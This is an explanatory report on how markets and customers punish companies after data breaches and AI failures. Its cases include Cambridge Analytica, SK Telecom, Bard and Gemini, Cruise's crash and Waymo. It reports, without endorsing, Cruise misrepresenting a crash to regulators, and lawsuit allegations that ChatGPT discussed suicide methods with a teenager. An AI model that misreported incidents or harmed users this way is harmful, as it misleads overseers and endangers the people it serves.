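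Customers may struggle to punish a company for a data breach, even though they seem well placed to do so. Tanimura and Wehrly point out that people whose data is leaked often have no direct relationship with the company responsible. Those who do, such as a bank's customers, may find switching a nuisance and have no guarantee that the next bank is safer.

Tanimura and Wehrly did find a reputational penalty of 0.46% in the 39 cases where a company lost its employees' data. This could be a real effect, since staff who distrust their employer might leave or ask for more pay. But share prices rose slightly in the ten cases of lost employee data that Acquisti and colleagues studied. Tanimura and Wehrly based their cost estimates on published averages, so they could easily have missed a small penalty for losing customer data.

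### The $104 billion estimate

In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found, by contrast, that when hackers stole personal financial information, shareholders lost much more than the attack's direct costs.

One study covered 307 cyberattacks on US companies from 2005 to 2017, leaving out lost laptops and mistakes by staff. In 118 cases with usable share prices, the hackers took financial information such as card or social security numbers, and shares fell by an average of 1.09% over three days. In the 47 cases where they took only other personal information, shares fell by 0.23%, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant over three days, though it was close to significant over five.

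Kamiya and colleagues also looked for damage in the companies' accounts by comparing victims that had lost financial information with similar companies that hackers had not attacked, over the three years before and after the attacks. The victims' sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to the others, mostly among large companies and retailers, and their credit ratings fell by about a third of a notch. The statistical evidence for both is borderline, but a change in sales is more direct evidence of lost customers than a change in the share price.

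Their most dramatic figure is a total loss of $104 billion in 75 attacks, but this includes only attacks that were followed by a fall in the share price. Known costs, such as repairs and legal penalties, account for only about 1% of the loss, which would make the reputational penalty enormous. However, the researchers had cost figures for just 21 of the attacks and counted the costs of the other 54 as zero.

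Counting only the cases where shares fell would show a large loss even if breaches had no effect. Suppose a share's unexplained movements over three days have a standard deviation of 2.6%, as in the example at the start of this report. About half of such shares would fall in any three days, by an average of roughly 2.1%. For the average company in the sample, worth $58.9 billion, that would be a "loss" of about $1.2 billion, close to the $1.4 billion average in the 75 attacks. Large companies' shares usually move less than this, but much of the $104 billion could still be ordinary price movement. The average across all attacks with usable prices, including those where shares rose, is a better guide. It was a fall of 0.84%, or $495 million for a company of average size.

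Individual cases can mislead in a similar way. In December 2013, the retailer Target announced that hackers had stolen information on tens of millions of its customers. Its shares fell 2.2% that day, reducing its market value by $890 million. Kamiya and colleagues note that Target's operating profit was $1.59 billion lower over the next four quarters than over the previous four. But Target was also losing a lot of money on an expansion into Canada, which it gave up in January 2015, so the breach cannot account for the whole drop.

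They found that shares fell by about four percentage points less when the board already had a clear duty to monitor the company's risks before the attack. If this result is right, investors would be punishing carelessness and not just bad luck, which would make reputation a better deterrent than the average losses suggest. The evidence for it is also borderline, and the gap looks implausibly large next to an average fall of about 1%.

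### Why a correction removes the average loss

Maréchal and colleagues studied 167 incidents at 73 companies from 2012 to 2022, identified from news headlines. Shares fell by an average of 0.89% compared with their own average return, or 0.74% after allowing for movements in the wider market. The 0.89% fall is about the same size as earlier estimates, but Maréchal and colleagues disagreed with earlier researchers about how sure anyone can be that it was not due to chance.

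To judge this, researchers divide the average fall by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance alone. A result of about 2 or more usually counts as statistically significant. If researchers underestimate the standard error, an ordinary fluctuation can appear significant. Maréchal and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated it for two reasons.

The first is that companies' shares move together. Suppose hackers breach ten technology companies in a month when investors are selling technology shares. All ten fall, and a simple calculation treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence, although one sell-off explains most of it. The correction multiplies the standard error by

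√(1 + (number of companies − 1) × average correlation)

The average correlation in the study was only 0.012, but with 48 companies that is enough to make the standard error 25% larger.

The second reason is that share prices swing more widely when a company is in the news. Some breached companies' shares drop sharply and others rise, with a much wider spread than in the quiet months researchers use to estimate normal returns. A standard error based on those months is therefore too small.

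Maréchal and colleagues report an average fall of 0.84% for 126 of the incidents, at 48 companies. Dividing that fall by its uncorrected standard error gives 2.58, which is comfortably significant. Correcting for shares that move together lowers the ratio to 2.10, and correcting for the wider swings as well lowers it to 1.23, far too low to rule out chance.

Even after the correction, the best estimate is still a fall of a little under 1%, but reactions vary so much that the average could plausibly be zero. An executive setting a security budget would learn that a breach might cost a great deal or nothing, and that the average is a poor guide to which.

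Companies lost more market value after data breaches than after other incidents such as ransomware, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. The median loss was only $105 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total. The 1.3% is only weakly significant, and Maréchal and colleagues do not report the full correction for it. They also tested 11 types of incident, and with that many tests, one will often look significant by chance. But the result is probably more than chance, because Campbell and colleagues and Kamiya and colleagues also found that stolen data matters most.

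The evidence for the 5.2% fall in health care is much weaker. The fall was not statistically significant in the main results, although Maréchal and colleagues mention an unpublished test in which it was. The dollar losses they report imply that the estimate is based on only about ten incidents. A different estimation method gave a positive effect for health care as a whole, but a 7.1% fall for health companies that had suffered data breaches. These results don't establish whether investors worry more about stolen medical records, though they may well do so, and such thefts can also lead to heavy penalties under US health privacy law.

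*Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices* (Ostertág and Stanek, 2025) found a larger fall, as did the earlier study of 54 attacks that companies reported as material. Across 48 notices of material attacks, share prices were down an average of 3.1% after five days and 2.7% after twenty. By the twentieth day, returns varied so widely that the average was no longer distinguishable from zero. Two of the companies were also heading for bankruptcy, partly or wholly for other reasons.

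### What customers do

Records of customer behavior show a much milder reaction to data breaches than customers say they would have. In one survey that Tanimura and Wehrly cite, 78% said they would be unlikely to keep shopping at a store after learning of a breach there.

*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) used purchase records from a retailer that sold through several channels. Hackers had taken only some customers' data, so the researchers could compare how spending changed among affected and unaffected customers after the announcement. The affected customers spent significantly less than the others, but many moved their purchases to the retailer's unbreached channels. The most loyal customers reacted least.

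The comparison could understate the total damage. If customers whose data was safe also got worried and spent less, the gap between the groups would not include that drop in spending. Even so, customers who were unhappy with the breached channel did not necessarily stop buying from the company.

Turjeman and Feinberg (2023), in *When the Data Are Out*, studied how people used Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, after hackers exposed its users. The breach affected the whole site and everyone knew about it, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers instead compared each group of users with people who had joined earlier, at the same stage of membership. After the breach was announced, users searched and sent messages less and deleted more photos. By the third week, there were signs that their activity was returning to normal.

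After a data breach at Zomato, an Indian food-delivery company, customers could easily protect themselves by paying the driver in cash. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, found that digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash right after the breach, but the gap had disappeared three months later. Few customers left, and breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects.

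In *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements*, Molitor found a similar pattern in revenue after a breach at a hotel company exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered.

Customers may come back after a breach because they feel safe again, or because they have given up on keeping their data private. The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* describes research in which a third of customers returned without changing their passwords. Angry customers complained, while fearful ones were more likely to stay away. A company that watches only for complaints could miss the fearful customers it is losing.

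Not every company recovers. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, which found that breached companies' shares had underperformed by 3.5% a year later. It also found that breached banks lost deposits and other breached companies lost sales. Returns over a year are hard to attribute to one event, but the falling deposits suggest that some customers leave even when switching takes effort.

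### SK Telecom and the price of leaving

A customer who stays with a company does not necessarily trust it. After a breach in 2015, the British telecoms company TalkTalk drew criticism for charging early termination fees to customers who wanted to leave (Knight and Nurse, 2020, *A Framework for Effective Corporate Communication after Cyber Security Incidents*). A 2025 breach at a South Korean company came close to an experiment on how much such fees matter, because the company dropped them partway through the aftermath.

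SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, announced in April 2025 that hackers had stolen data from its systems for identifying customers' SIM cards. The breach put nearly all of its roughly 23 million subscribers at risk of having criminals copy their SIM cards and take over their phone numbers.

About 125,000 customers had left in March, a fairly ordinary month. In May, about 440,000 left, some 355,000 of them for the two main rivals, KT and LG Uplus. Many subscribers had to pay a fee to leave before their contract ended, and departures slowed in June.

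On July 4, government investigators concluded that SK Telecom had been negligent and should let customers leave without paying cancellation fees. The company agreed to waive the fees for anyone who had left since the breach or left by July 14.

| Period in 2025 | Customers who moved to KT or LG Uplus | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| May, with exit fees | about 355,000 | 11,500 |
| July 5–14, without exit fees | about 166,000 | 16,600 |

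Customers left at a higher daily rate in July than in May, even though the news was more than two months old and the angriest customers had probably already gone, so the fees had been holding some people back. The ten-day deadline also pushed people who might have left later to leave at once, and rivals were offering generous discounts on phones. Even so, only 166,000 customers, about 0.7% of SK Telecom's subscribers, left during the ten days when they could do so free of charge.

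About 835,000 customers left SK Telecom between the announcement and the end of the waiver. The company also gained some customers over the same period, so its net loss was about 600,000, or 2.6% of its subscribers. Part of the net loss was due to a government order to stop signing up new customers for several weeks while the company replaced SIM cards.

The company also spent heavily to keep its remaining customers. It halved their phone bills for August and gave them extra data. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2025 was about 90% lower than a year earlier, mainly because of these discounts. The threat of customers leaving can therefore cost a company a lot even if few of them leave, and subscriber counts would not show that cost.

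KT soon had a breach of its own and waived its exit fees for two weeks from the end of December 2025. About 310,000 customers left, and nearly two-thirds of them went to SK Telecom. Either they had forgiven SK Telecom within a year, or they cared more about its discounts.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's largest privacy scandal began with a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people took the quiz, but the app also collected data about their Facebook friends, gathering 87 million records in all. The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used the data for targeted advertising. Facebook learned of this in late 2015 and banned the app but did not tell users, according to *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues, 2026).

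The Guardian and The New York Times published the Cambridge Analytica story in March 2018, with the help of a whistleblower. Facebook's shares fell 7% on the next trading day. By March 27 they were about 18% below their price before the story, a loss of roughly $95 billion. By May 10 they had recovered the full loss, helped by a quarterly report showing revenue up 49% from a year earlier.

The residual method would have given a badly misleading answer here. The first day's fall was worth about $37 billion and the fine was $5 billion, so the method would have attributed up to $32 billion to lost trust. Two months later, the loss had disappeared. Investors had either overestimated the damage or received enough good news to make up for it.

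In July 2018, Facebook's shares fell 19% in one day after the company forecast slower growth and higher costs. The Cambridge Analytica scandal may have contributed, since Facebook was spending more on security and giving users more control over their data. But a new EU privacy law had also just come into force, and people were moving to parts of Facebook's services that earned less from advertising. Nobody can say how much of the fall was a delayed effect of the scandal.

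Facebook's users mostly stayed. The company reported 2.20 billion monthly users in March 2018 and 2.32 billion at the end of the year. Daily users in the United States and Canada held steady at about 185 million, while the number in Europe dipped slightly and then recovered. Schlackl and colleagues note that market researchers reported a loss of 15 million US users, which contradicts the company's account. Facebook had an interest in reporting growth, but it would have faced serious legal trouble for giving investors false figures.

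Facebook had a web page that told users whether the app had taken their data. Schlackl and colleagues surveyed 380 users before and after they saw this notice, and 183 of them again six months later. Those who learned that they were victims lost somewhat more trust in Facebook than the others did and were less inclined to keep using it. These differences were small and disappeared within six months. Because the study compared victims with other users, it could not detect a loss of trust that both groups shared.

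In a follow-up experiment with 653 people, the researchers found signs that users who felt unable to leave adjusted their attitudes to match. If quitting means losing touch with friends, it is more comfortable to decide the breach wasn't so bad. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* concludes that continued use may reflect the difficulty of switching rather than renewed confidence.

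Facebook also made its money from advertisers rather than users, and the scandal had not harmed the advertisers. They had little reason to go elsewhere as long as people kept using Facebook. A few paused their campaigns, but Facebook's revenue still grew by 37% in 2018.

In July 2019, news broke that the US Federal Trade Commission had approved a $5 billion settlement with Facebook, by far the largest privacy penalty the agency had ever imposed. Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2% that day, adding about $10 billion to the company's value. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a fine of up to $5 billion, so the share price already reflected the cost. Investors were probably relieved that the settlement left its advertising business largely intact.

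### Yahoo and 23andMe

Yahoo's data breaches led to a loss that is stated in a contract. In July 2016, the telecoms company Verizon agreed to buy Yahoo's internet business for $4.83 billion. Before the sale went through, Yahoo disclosed two breaches, one affecting at least 500 million accounts and the other more than a billion. In February 2017, the companies cut the price by $350 million, or about 7%, and Yahoo agreed to pay half the cost of some of the resulting lawsuits and investigations.

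The $350 million price cut reflected the legal risks Verizon was taking on as well as the damage to Yahoo's reputation. Verizon could act on its doubts in a way that a single email user could not, because its purchase was very large, it had not yet paid, and Yahoo had few other buyers. If the breaches had come to light a year later, Verizon would already have owned the business and borne the loss itself.

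23andMe, which sold DNA tests by post, announced in October 2023 that hackers had got into customer accounts. It later found that they had obtained information about 6.9 million people. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, though the breach may not have been the cause.

However, much of the damage came before the breach, when the company's shares lost more than 90% of their peak value. The company had never made an annual profit, and most customers bought one test and had no reason to buy another. An exclusive research deal with the drugmaker GSK had also ended. The breach added legal claims, including a $30 million settlement, and probably put off some new buyers, but a healthy company might have survived it.

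23andMe's bankruptcy seems to have alarmed customers more than the breach did. In the months after the filing, about 1.9 million people, or 15% of customers, asked the company to delete their data. They did not know who would own their genetic information or what the new owner would do with it. They also lost nothing by deleting it, since they had already received their results.

### Why some losses last

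Whether a loss is brief or permanent matters more than how bad it looks in the first week. The company from the earlier examples earns $100 million a year, and its later profits are worth $1 billion today. If a breach lowers its profit by 10% for three months, it loses $2.5 million. A permanent 2.6% drop in profit, in line with SK Telecom's net loss of subscribers, would cost it $26 million. With a 20% yearly chance of exposure, the brief loss justifies spending up to $500,000 a year on caution, and the permanent one up to $5.2 million.

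Losses tend to be brief when customers can protect themselves without leaving. Zomato's customers paid in cash, the retailer's customers bought through another channel, and Ashley Madison's users deleted their photos. These precautions cost the companies little, and most people stopped taking them after a while.

Customers also react less to old breaches and scandals if they think these are a poor guide to what will happen next. A company that has changed its passwords and hired security experts can plausibly claim that the problem is over. In 2025, by contrast, the sale of 23andMe created a new risk for its customers that nobody could yet judge.

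Losses are more likely to last when the news arrives just before someone makes a large decision that is hard to reverse. Verizon had not yet completed its purchase of Yahoo when Yahoo disclosed its breaches. A lender that raises a company's interest rate after a breach may lock in the higher rate for years. Customers who have already switched phone companies are also less likely to return, because switching back would be just as inconvenient.

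AI developers sell to both individuals and large organizations. If a chatbot leaks private conversations, a subscriber can stop discussing her health with it but keep using it for work, so the developer loses little business. A hospital group about to choose a model for all its clinics can withhold much more. If it picks a rival and builds its systems around that company's model, it may not reconsider for years.

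## How stock markets respond to AI product failures

Share prices usually fall a little when a listed company's AI product fails in public. Few studies have measured this, most of them are small, and one appears to report gains as losses. The best-known cases involve Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose shares dropped after a faulty chatbot demonstration in 2023 and again after a row over AI-generated images in 2024. The shares recovered within two months both times, and investors seem to have worried mainly that Google was falling behind its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when their failures occurred, so the evidence comes from other companies.

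### Average losses

Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, found in an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies that the failures lowered the companies' value. Small companies' shares fell more than large companies', partly because the same cost is a bigger share of a small company's value. The losses were also larger in more recent years. Investors may have learned to take AI failures more seriously, or companies may depend on AI more than they used to.

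Inaccurate results cost companies the most, followed by safety failures, privacy failures and unfair treatment. This roughly fits the pattern that companies lose more for harming customers than for harming outsiders. A customer who gets wrong answers has a reason to leave, while a job applicant rejected by biased software was usually never the developer's customer. But the 120 failures include only about 30 of each type, so the exact order could easily change with another sample.

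*The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, also found little reaction to unfairness. It examined the share prices of ten large US technology companies on days when stories about biased AI broke, and found no consistent, statistically significant abnormal returns. However, a sample of ten very large companies could only have detected a big effect.

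Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias*, found that share prices reacted less to a failure when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the failure in advance, in which case the share price was already lower and reflected part of the penalty. But if even a vague warning softens the reaction, companies can easily reduce the penalty without becoming any more careful.

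### Fines under European privacy law

*Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) examined 31 fines imposed on listed companies or their subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. European authorities issued the fines under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Each fine was at least €450,000, and they totalled €1.83 billion. The event window ran from five trading days before the fine to five days after, to allow for leaks and slow reactions.

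Only three of the 31 reactions were statistically significant, with reported losses of 8.9% at Google, 10.8% at the credit agency Equifax and 13.4% at Amazon. Chance alone would normally produce one or two significant results. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues concluded that some companies treat fines as a price they are willing to pay, and that their shareholders don't mind.

The three losses are probably not real. The study dates Amazon's €746 million fine to February 11, 2022, but Amazon had disclosed it in July 2021. On the first day of the study's window, Amazon's shares jumped 13.5% after its quarterly results. They ended the window about 10% higher, while the wider market fell. The abnormal return must therefore have been a gain, about as large as the loss the study reports. Equifax's shares also jumped by about 15% during its window, again after good results, so the study seems to have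 reversed the sign there too.

The window for Google's €5 million fine falls in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing wild swings in share prices. The fine was too small to explain an 8.9% move in Alphabet's shares, which was worth more than $70 billion at the time.

The study also reports better returns for companies with several fines, such as Meta, and attributes this to investors getting used to repeat offenders. If the signs are wrong throughout, repeat offenders actually did worse.

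The sample also has little to do with AI. It includes British Airways, which had failed to protect customers' data from hackers, and the clothing chain H&M, which had kept notes on its employees' private lives. The 11-day window is so long that a modest reaction would be nearly impossible to detect. A share whose unexplained daily movement has a standard deviation of 2% will typically move 6.6% over 11 days for unrelated reasons. The study is therefore weak evidence even for its most plausible finding, that investors mostly ignored the fines.

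### Why a 21% average means little

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average short-term loss of 21.04%. This is many times the average in the studies of data breaches and software flaws, but it comes from only five US companies.

With only five companies, one or two large losses can determine the average. If three companies had lost 2% each, the other two would have had to lose about 50% each to produce the average loss of 21%. The average is also very uncertain. If the five losses had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a hypothetical figure, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 58% to a gain of 16%. Any realistic figure for shares this volatile would give a very wide interval.

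A financial company that loses a fifth of its value in a short time usually has other problems. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than those without. The incidents may have contributed to that, but investors may also have been selling because the companies were already in trouble. Across the financial industry, the loss was 0.13% over three days, which is no more than an ordinary movement.

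### Fear of failures that haven't happened

Investors may also lower their valuations of companies they expect to handle AI badly, before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this effect after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They expected the release to make investors more aware of AI's abilities and of the leaks, discrimination and false information it could cause.

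The measure of how well companies manage such risks was their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors buy from specialist agencies. These ratings seem to be somewhat informative, since a company with a score one point higher on the ten-point scale was about one percentage point less likely to suffer a cyberattack or data breach in 2023 or 2024.

In their model, the chance of a serious failure is

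baseline risk + η × AI use × (1 − quality of risk management)²

AI use and quality both run from 0 to 1, and η is the extra risk that AI brings to a badly managed company. Because the risk depends on (1 − quality)², the worst companies gain the most from improving. Raising quality from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the squared term from 0.81 to 0.25, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the term only from 0.25 to 0.01. If ChatGPT made investors raise their estimate of η, shares in badly managed companies that used a lot of AI should have fallen the most.

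Ceccarelli and Wang compared the stock returns of 1,830 US companies from one trading day before the release to ten days after. Shares in the lowest-rated fifth fell by 2.9% relative to normal returns, while those in the highest-rated fifth rose by about 1%. After controls for industry, size, debt and profitability, the lowest-rated fifth still did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, but the better-rated groups did not clearly differ from one another. Low-rated companies that were also heavily exposed to AI did about a further 4.8 points worse. Of the ratings' components, privacy and data security were the most strongly linked to returns.

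Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts for low-rated companies any more than for others. But put options that pay out after a very large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for low-rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for bearing the risk of a rare disaster. That would make raising money more expensive for these companies, which is one form of reputational penalty.

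The first of two reasons to doubt this effect is its timing. It was not statistically significant in the three days around the release and built up only over the following two weeks, when investors had plenty of other news. On the day of the release, the head of the US central bank signaled slower interest-rate rises and the stock market gained 3%. Controls for debt and sensitivity to the market reduce the influence of such news, but may not remove it completely.

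A second event supports their explanation. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and press reports linked the decision to disagreements about safety. Over four trading days, the lowest-rated fifth of companies again did worse than the middle fifth, by 0.8 points. That difference was only borderline significant, but the link between ratings and returns was again stronger among companies heavily exposed to AI.

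The later returns are the other reason for doubt. Among companies heavily exposed to AI, an investor who bought the lowest-rated fifth and bet against the highest-rated fifth at the start of 2023 would have made about 55% in two years. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the reward for bearing the extra risk, but it is far too large for that. If a share that returns 5% a year falls by 5% and its expected profits don't change, new buyers earn about 5.3% a year. The portfolio earned roughly 20% a year after the usual adjustments for risk. Most of that must come from something else, such as luck with the 40 or so companies on each side, or a recovery from an overreaction in December 2022.

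The study excludes technology companies, so it provides evidence about companies that use AI but very little about those that develop it. ChatGPT's release was good for some developers' sales, and an ESG rating doesn't measure how thoroughly a lab tests its models. The study still suggests that investors can penalize a company for a reputation for carelessness before a failure occurs. If they also penalized developers this way, a developer could gain from being careful even when it thought nobody would catch a particular mistake.

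### Alphabet's two AI embarrassments

On February 8, 2023, Reuters reported that Google's new chatbot, Bard, had made a mistake in an advertisement. Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, a loss of about $100 billion. The wider market fell 1.1%, so the abnormal return was around −6.5%, a loss of around $90 billion.

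Nobody suffered any harm. The public could not use Bard yet, and it had no paying customers to lose. But investors could compare it with a rival product, because Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the day before. On the day Alphabet's shares fell, Google also held an event in Paris that disappointed people who had hoped for an answer to Microsoft. The shares had risen 4.6% the previous day, so more than half of the fall only reversed that gain.

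Microsoft provides the best evidence that investors were not reacting to the mistake itself. About a week later, the researcher Dmitri Brereton pointed out that Bing had made mistakes in its own demonstration, including false financial figures for the clothing company Gap. These were arguably worse than an error about a telescope, since people might invest money based on them. Microsoft's shares barely moved, apparently because investors forgave errors from the company they thought was ahead.

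The Gemini case looks more like a loss of trust. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people on February 22. Google's shares hardly moved for two days, then fell 4.4% the following Monday, a loss of about $80 billion in market value. Some analysts worried that part of the public would stop trusting Google's answers, which would threaten its search business as well as the chatbot.

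| | Bard demonstration | Gemini images |
|---|---|---|
| Share price before the fall | $107.64 | $143.96 |
| After one day | $99.37 | $137.57 |
| Back above the earlier price | April 2023 | March 2024 |
| End of the year | $139.69 | $189.30 |

Good news about Google's products was a major reason for both recoveries. In May 2023, the shares rose strongly after the company showed how it would add AI to its search engine. On March 18, 2024, they gained 4.6% and passed their earlier price after Bloomberg reported that Apple was discussing using Gemini in the iPhone. Apple, a very demanding customer, was still willing to negotiate less than a month after the scandal. Apple and Google announced a deal in January 2026.

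These prices could still mask a lasting loss of trust. Alphabet's shares more than recovered because the whole AI industry boomed, and they might have risen further without the two embarrassments. But there is no sign of a permanent loss close to $80 billion.

The fear of looking weak can push a company to test more or to test less, whereas the fear of looking careless only pushes it to test more. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that another month of testing would lower the chance of an embarrassing launch from 20% to 5%. If such a launch costs $90 billion in market value, the extra month saves an expected $13.5 billion. But if the delay has a 20% chance of convincing investors that the company is behind, at the same cost, its expected cost is $18 billion, and the company should launch now.

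### Cruise after the San Francisco crash

Cruise, the driverless-taxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, is a better test of how the stock market responds to harm and dishonesty. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

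Cruise kept operating for another three weeks. On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said that Cruise had shown it a video that stopped before the dragging, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired later reported that staff had tried to play the full video to officials but had connection problems, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

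GM's share price is almost useless for measuring the damage. The shares fell about 2% on the day of Cruise's suspension, but that morning GM had also published its quarterly results and withdrawn its profit forecast because of a strike. The shares rose more than 9% a month later, when GM announced that it would spend about $1 billion less on Cruise in 2024 and buy back $10 billion of its own shares. They rose again in after-hours trading in December 2024, when GM said it would stop funding the driverless taxis.

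Investors mostly seem to have regarded Cruise as a drain on GM's cash, and the buyback probably explains most of the 9% rise. Either way, investors did not obviously punish GM's managers. The damage to Cruise itself was much clearer. Its chief executive resigned, it laid off about a quarter of its staff, and by early 2024 it had cut its own valuation of its shares by more than half.

The official penalties were tiny by comparison. Cruise paid just over $2.1 million: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency and $500,000 to settle the criminal case. It also reportedly paid the victim between $8 million and $12 million. Losing permission to operate cost Cruise far more, and it lost that permission partly because officials no longer believed what the company told them.

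Cruise's dishonesty also hurt its ability to compete, because of the suspension. Cruise lost a year in which Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, kept expanding, reaching more than 150,000 paid rides a week by October 2024. When GM gave up on driverless taxis, it cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. An honest account might not have saved Cruise, since its cars had already blocked fire engines and annoyed city officials, but it would have given the state one less reason to take every driverless Cruise car off the road.

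### Waymo in 2026

Waymo's experience suggests that regulators are more lenient with a company they trust. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it had contacted the federal safety agency the same day. The agency opened an investigation, but Waymo kept operating, and less than two weeks later it announced that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Investors went ahead despite the accident, although they had probably agreed to most of this beforehand, and the child's injuries were much less serious than those of the woman in San Francisco.

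On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It also paused driverless freeway rides elsewhere in the country, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

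The state acted even though the freeway incidents had injured nobody. It restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, whereas Cruise had lost permission for all its driverless cars. The comparison is imperfect because of the lack of injuries, but it fits the idea that officials punish a company more severely when they can't trust its account of what happened.

Waymo also had a good safety record. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That gives passengers a good reason to keep using the service after a single bad story. The record is much weaker evidence about freeways, which Waymo opened to ordinary passengers only in November 2025, and an average can hide problems in rare situations such as construction closures. In November 2026, Carscoops reported that Waymo had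 issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of them for a problem it could not yet fix.

Alphabet is too large for its share price to be a useful measure of what the suspension cost. Even a 10% fall in Waymo's value, or $12.6 billion, would be only 0.3% of the $4 trillion Alphabet was worth in January 2026. The price investors pay in Waymo's next funding round would be a better measure, though it will also depend on how quickly Waymo's competitors have grown by then.

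## What frontier AI labs have lost when caught

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not publicly traded when most of their failures came to light, so outsiders had no share prices to watch and had to judge the loss of trust from app uninstalls, cancelled contracts, resignations and government bans. Much of this information comes from the labs themselves, and their rapid growth hides all but the largest losses.

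ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion in September 2026, an average gain of about 8 million a week. If a scandal had permanently driven away 8 million people, or 1% of the October total, OpenAI would have reached 1.2 billion about a week later, and nobody outside the company would have noticed.

### Users

On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), but many ChatGPT users were still furious, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged them to cancel.

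Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times Friday's rate, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. The number of people using the app in the United States fell by 13% that day and by another 5% on Sunday, but it was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Most of the drop in use was likely routine, since people probably use ChatGPT less at weekends.

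Claude rose from 124th place in Apple's US app store in late January to first, and its daily US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. A scandal at the market leader can therefore help a small rival much more than it hurts the leader.

*Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (Everything-PR, 2026) reported that by June QuitGPT was claiming 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described the campaign as still gaining attention that month. If all 700,000 had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, a little over 1% of its reported 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. The true loss was surely smaller, because many of them must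 have had free accounts and people could pledge without cancelling. Even so, OpenAI revised the agreement within days of the first protests.

Users reacted less when the alleged victims were users themselves. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. In November, other families and users filed seven more suits, four of them over deaths.

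OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users, so that is 1.2 million people a week. The estimate counts these users whatever the cause of their distress, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 700 million in early August to more than 800 million in early October, though the scandal should have driven users away if customers punish companies for harming customers. Most users probably didn't think they were at risk, and the parents who were most alarmed often weren't users themselves.

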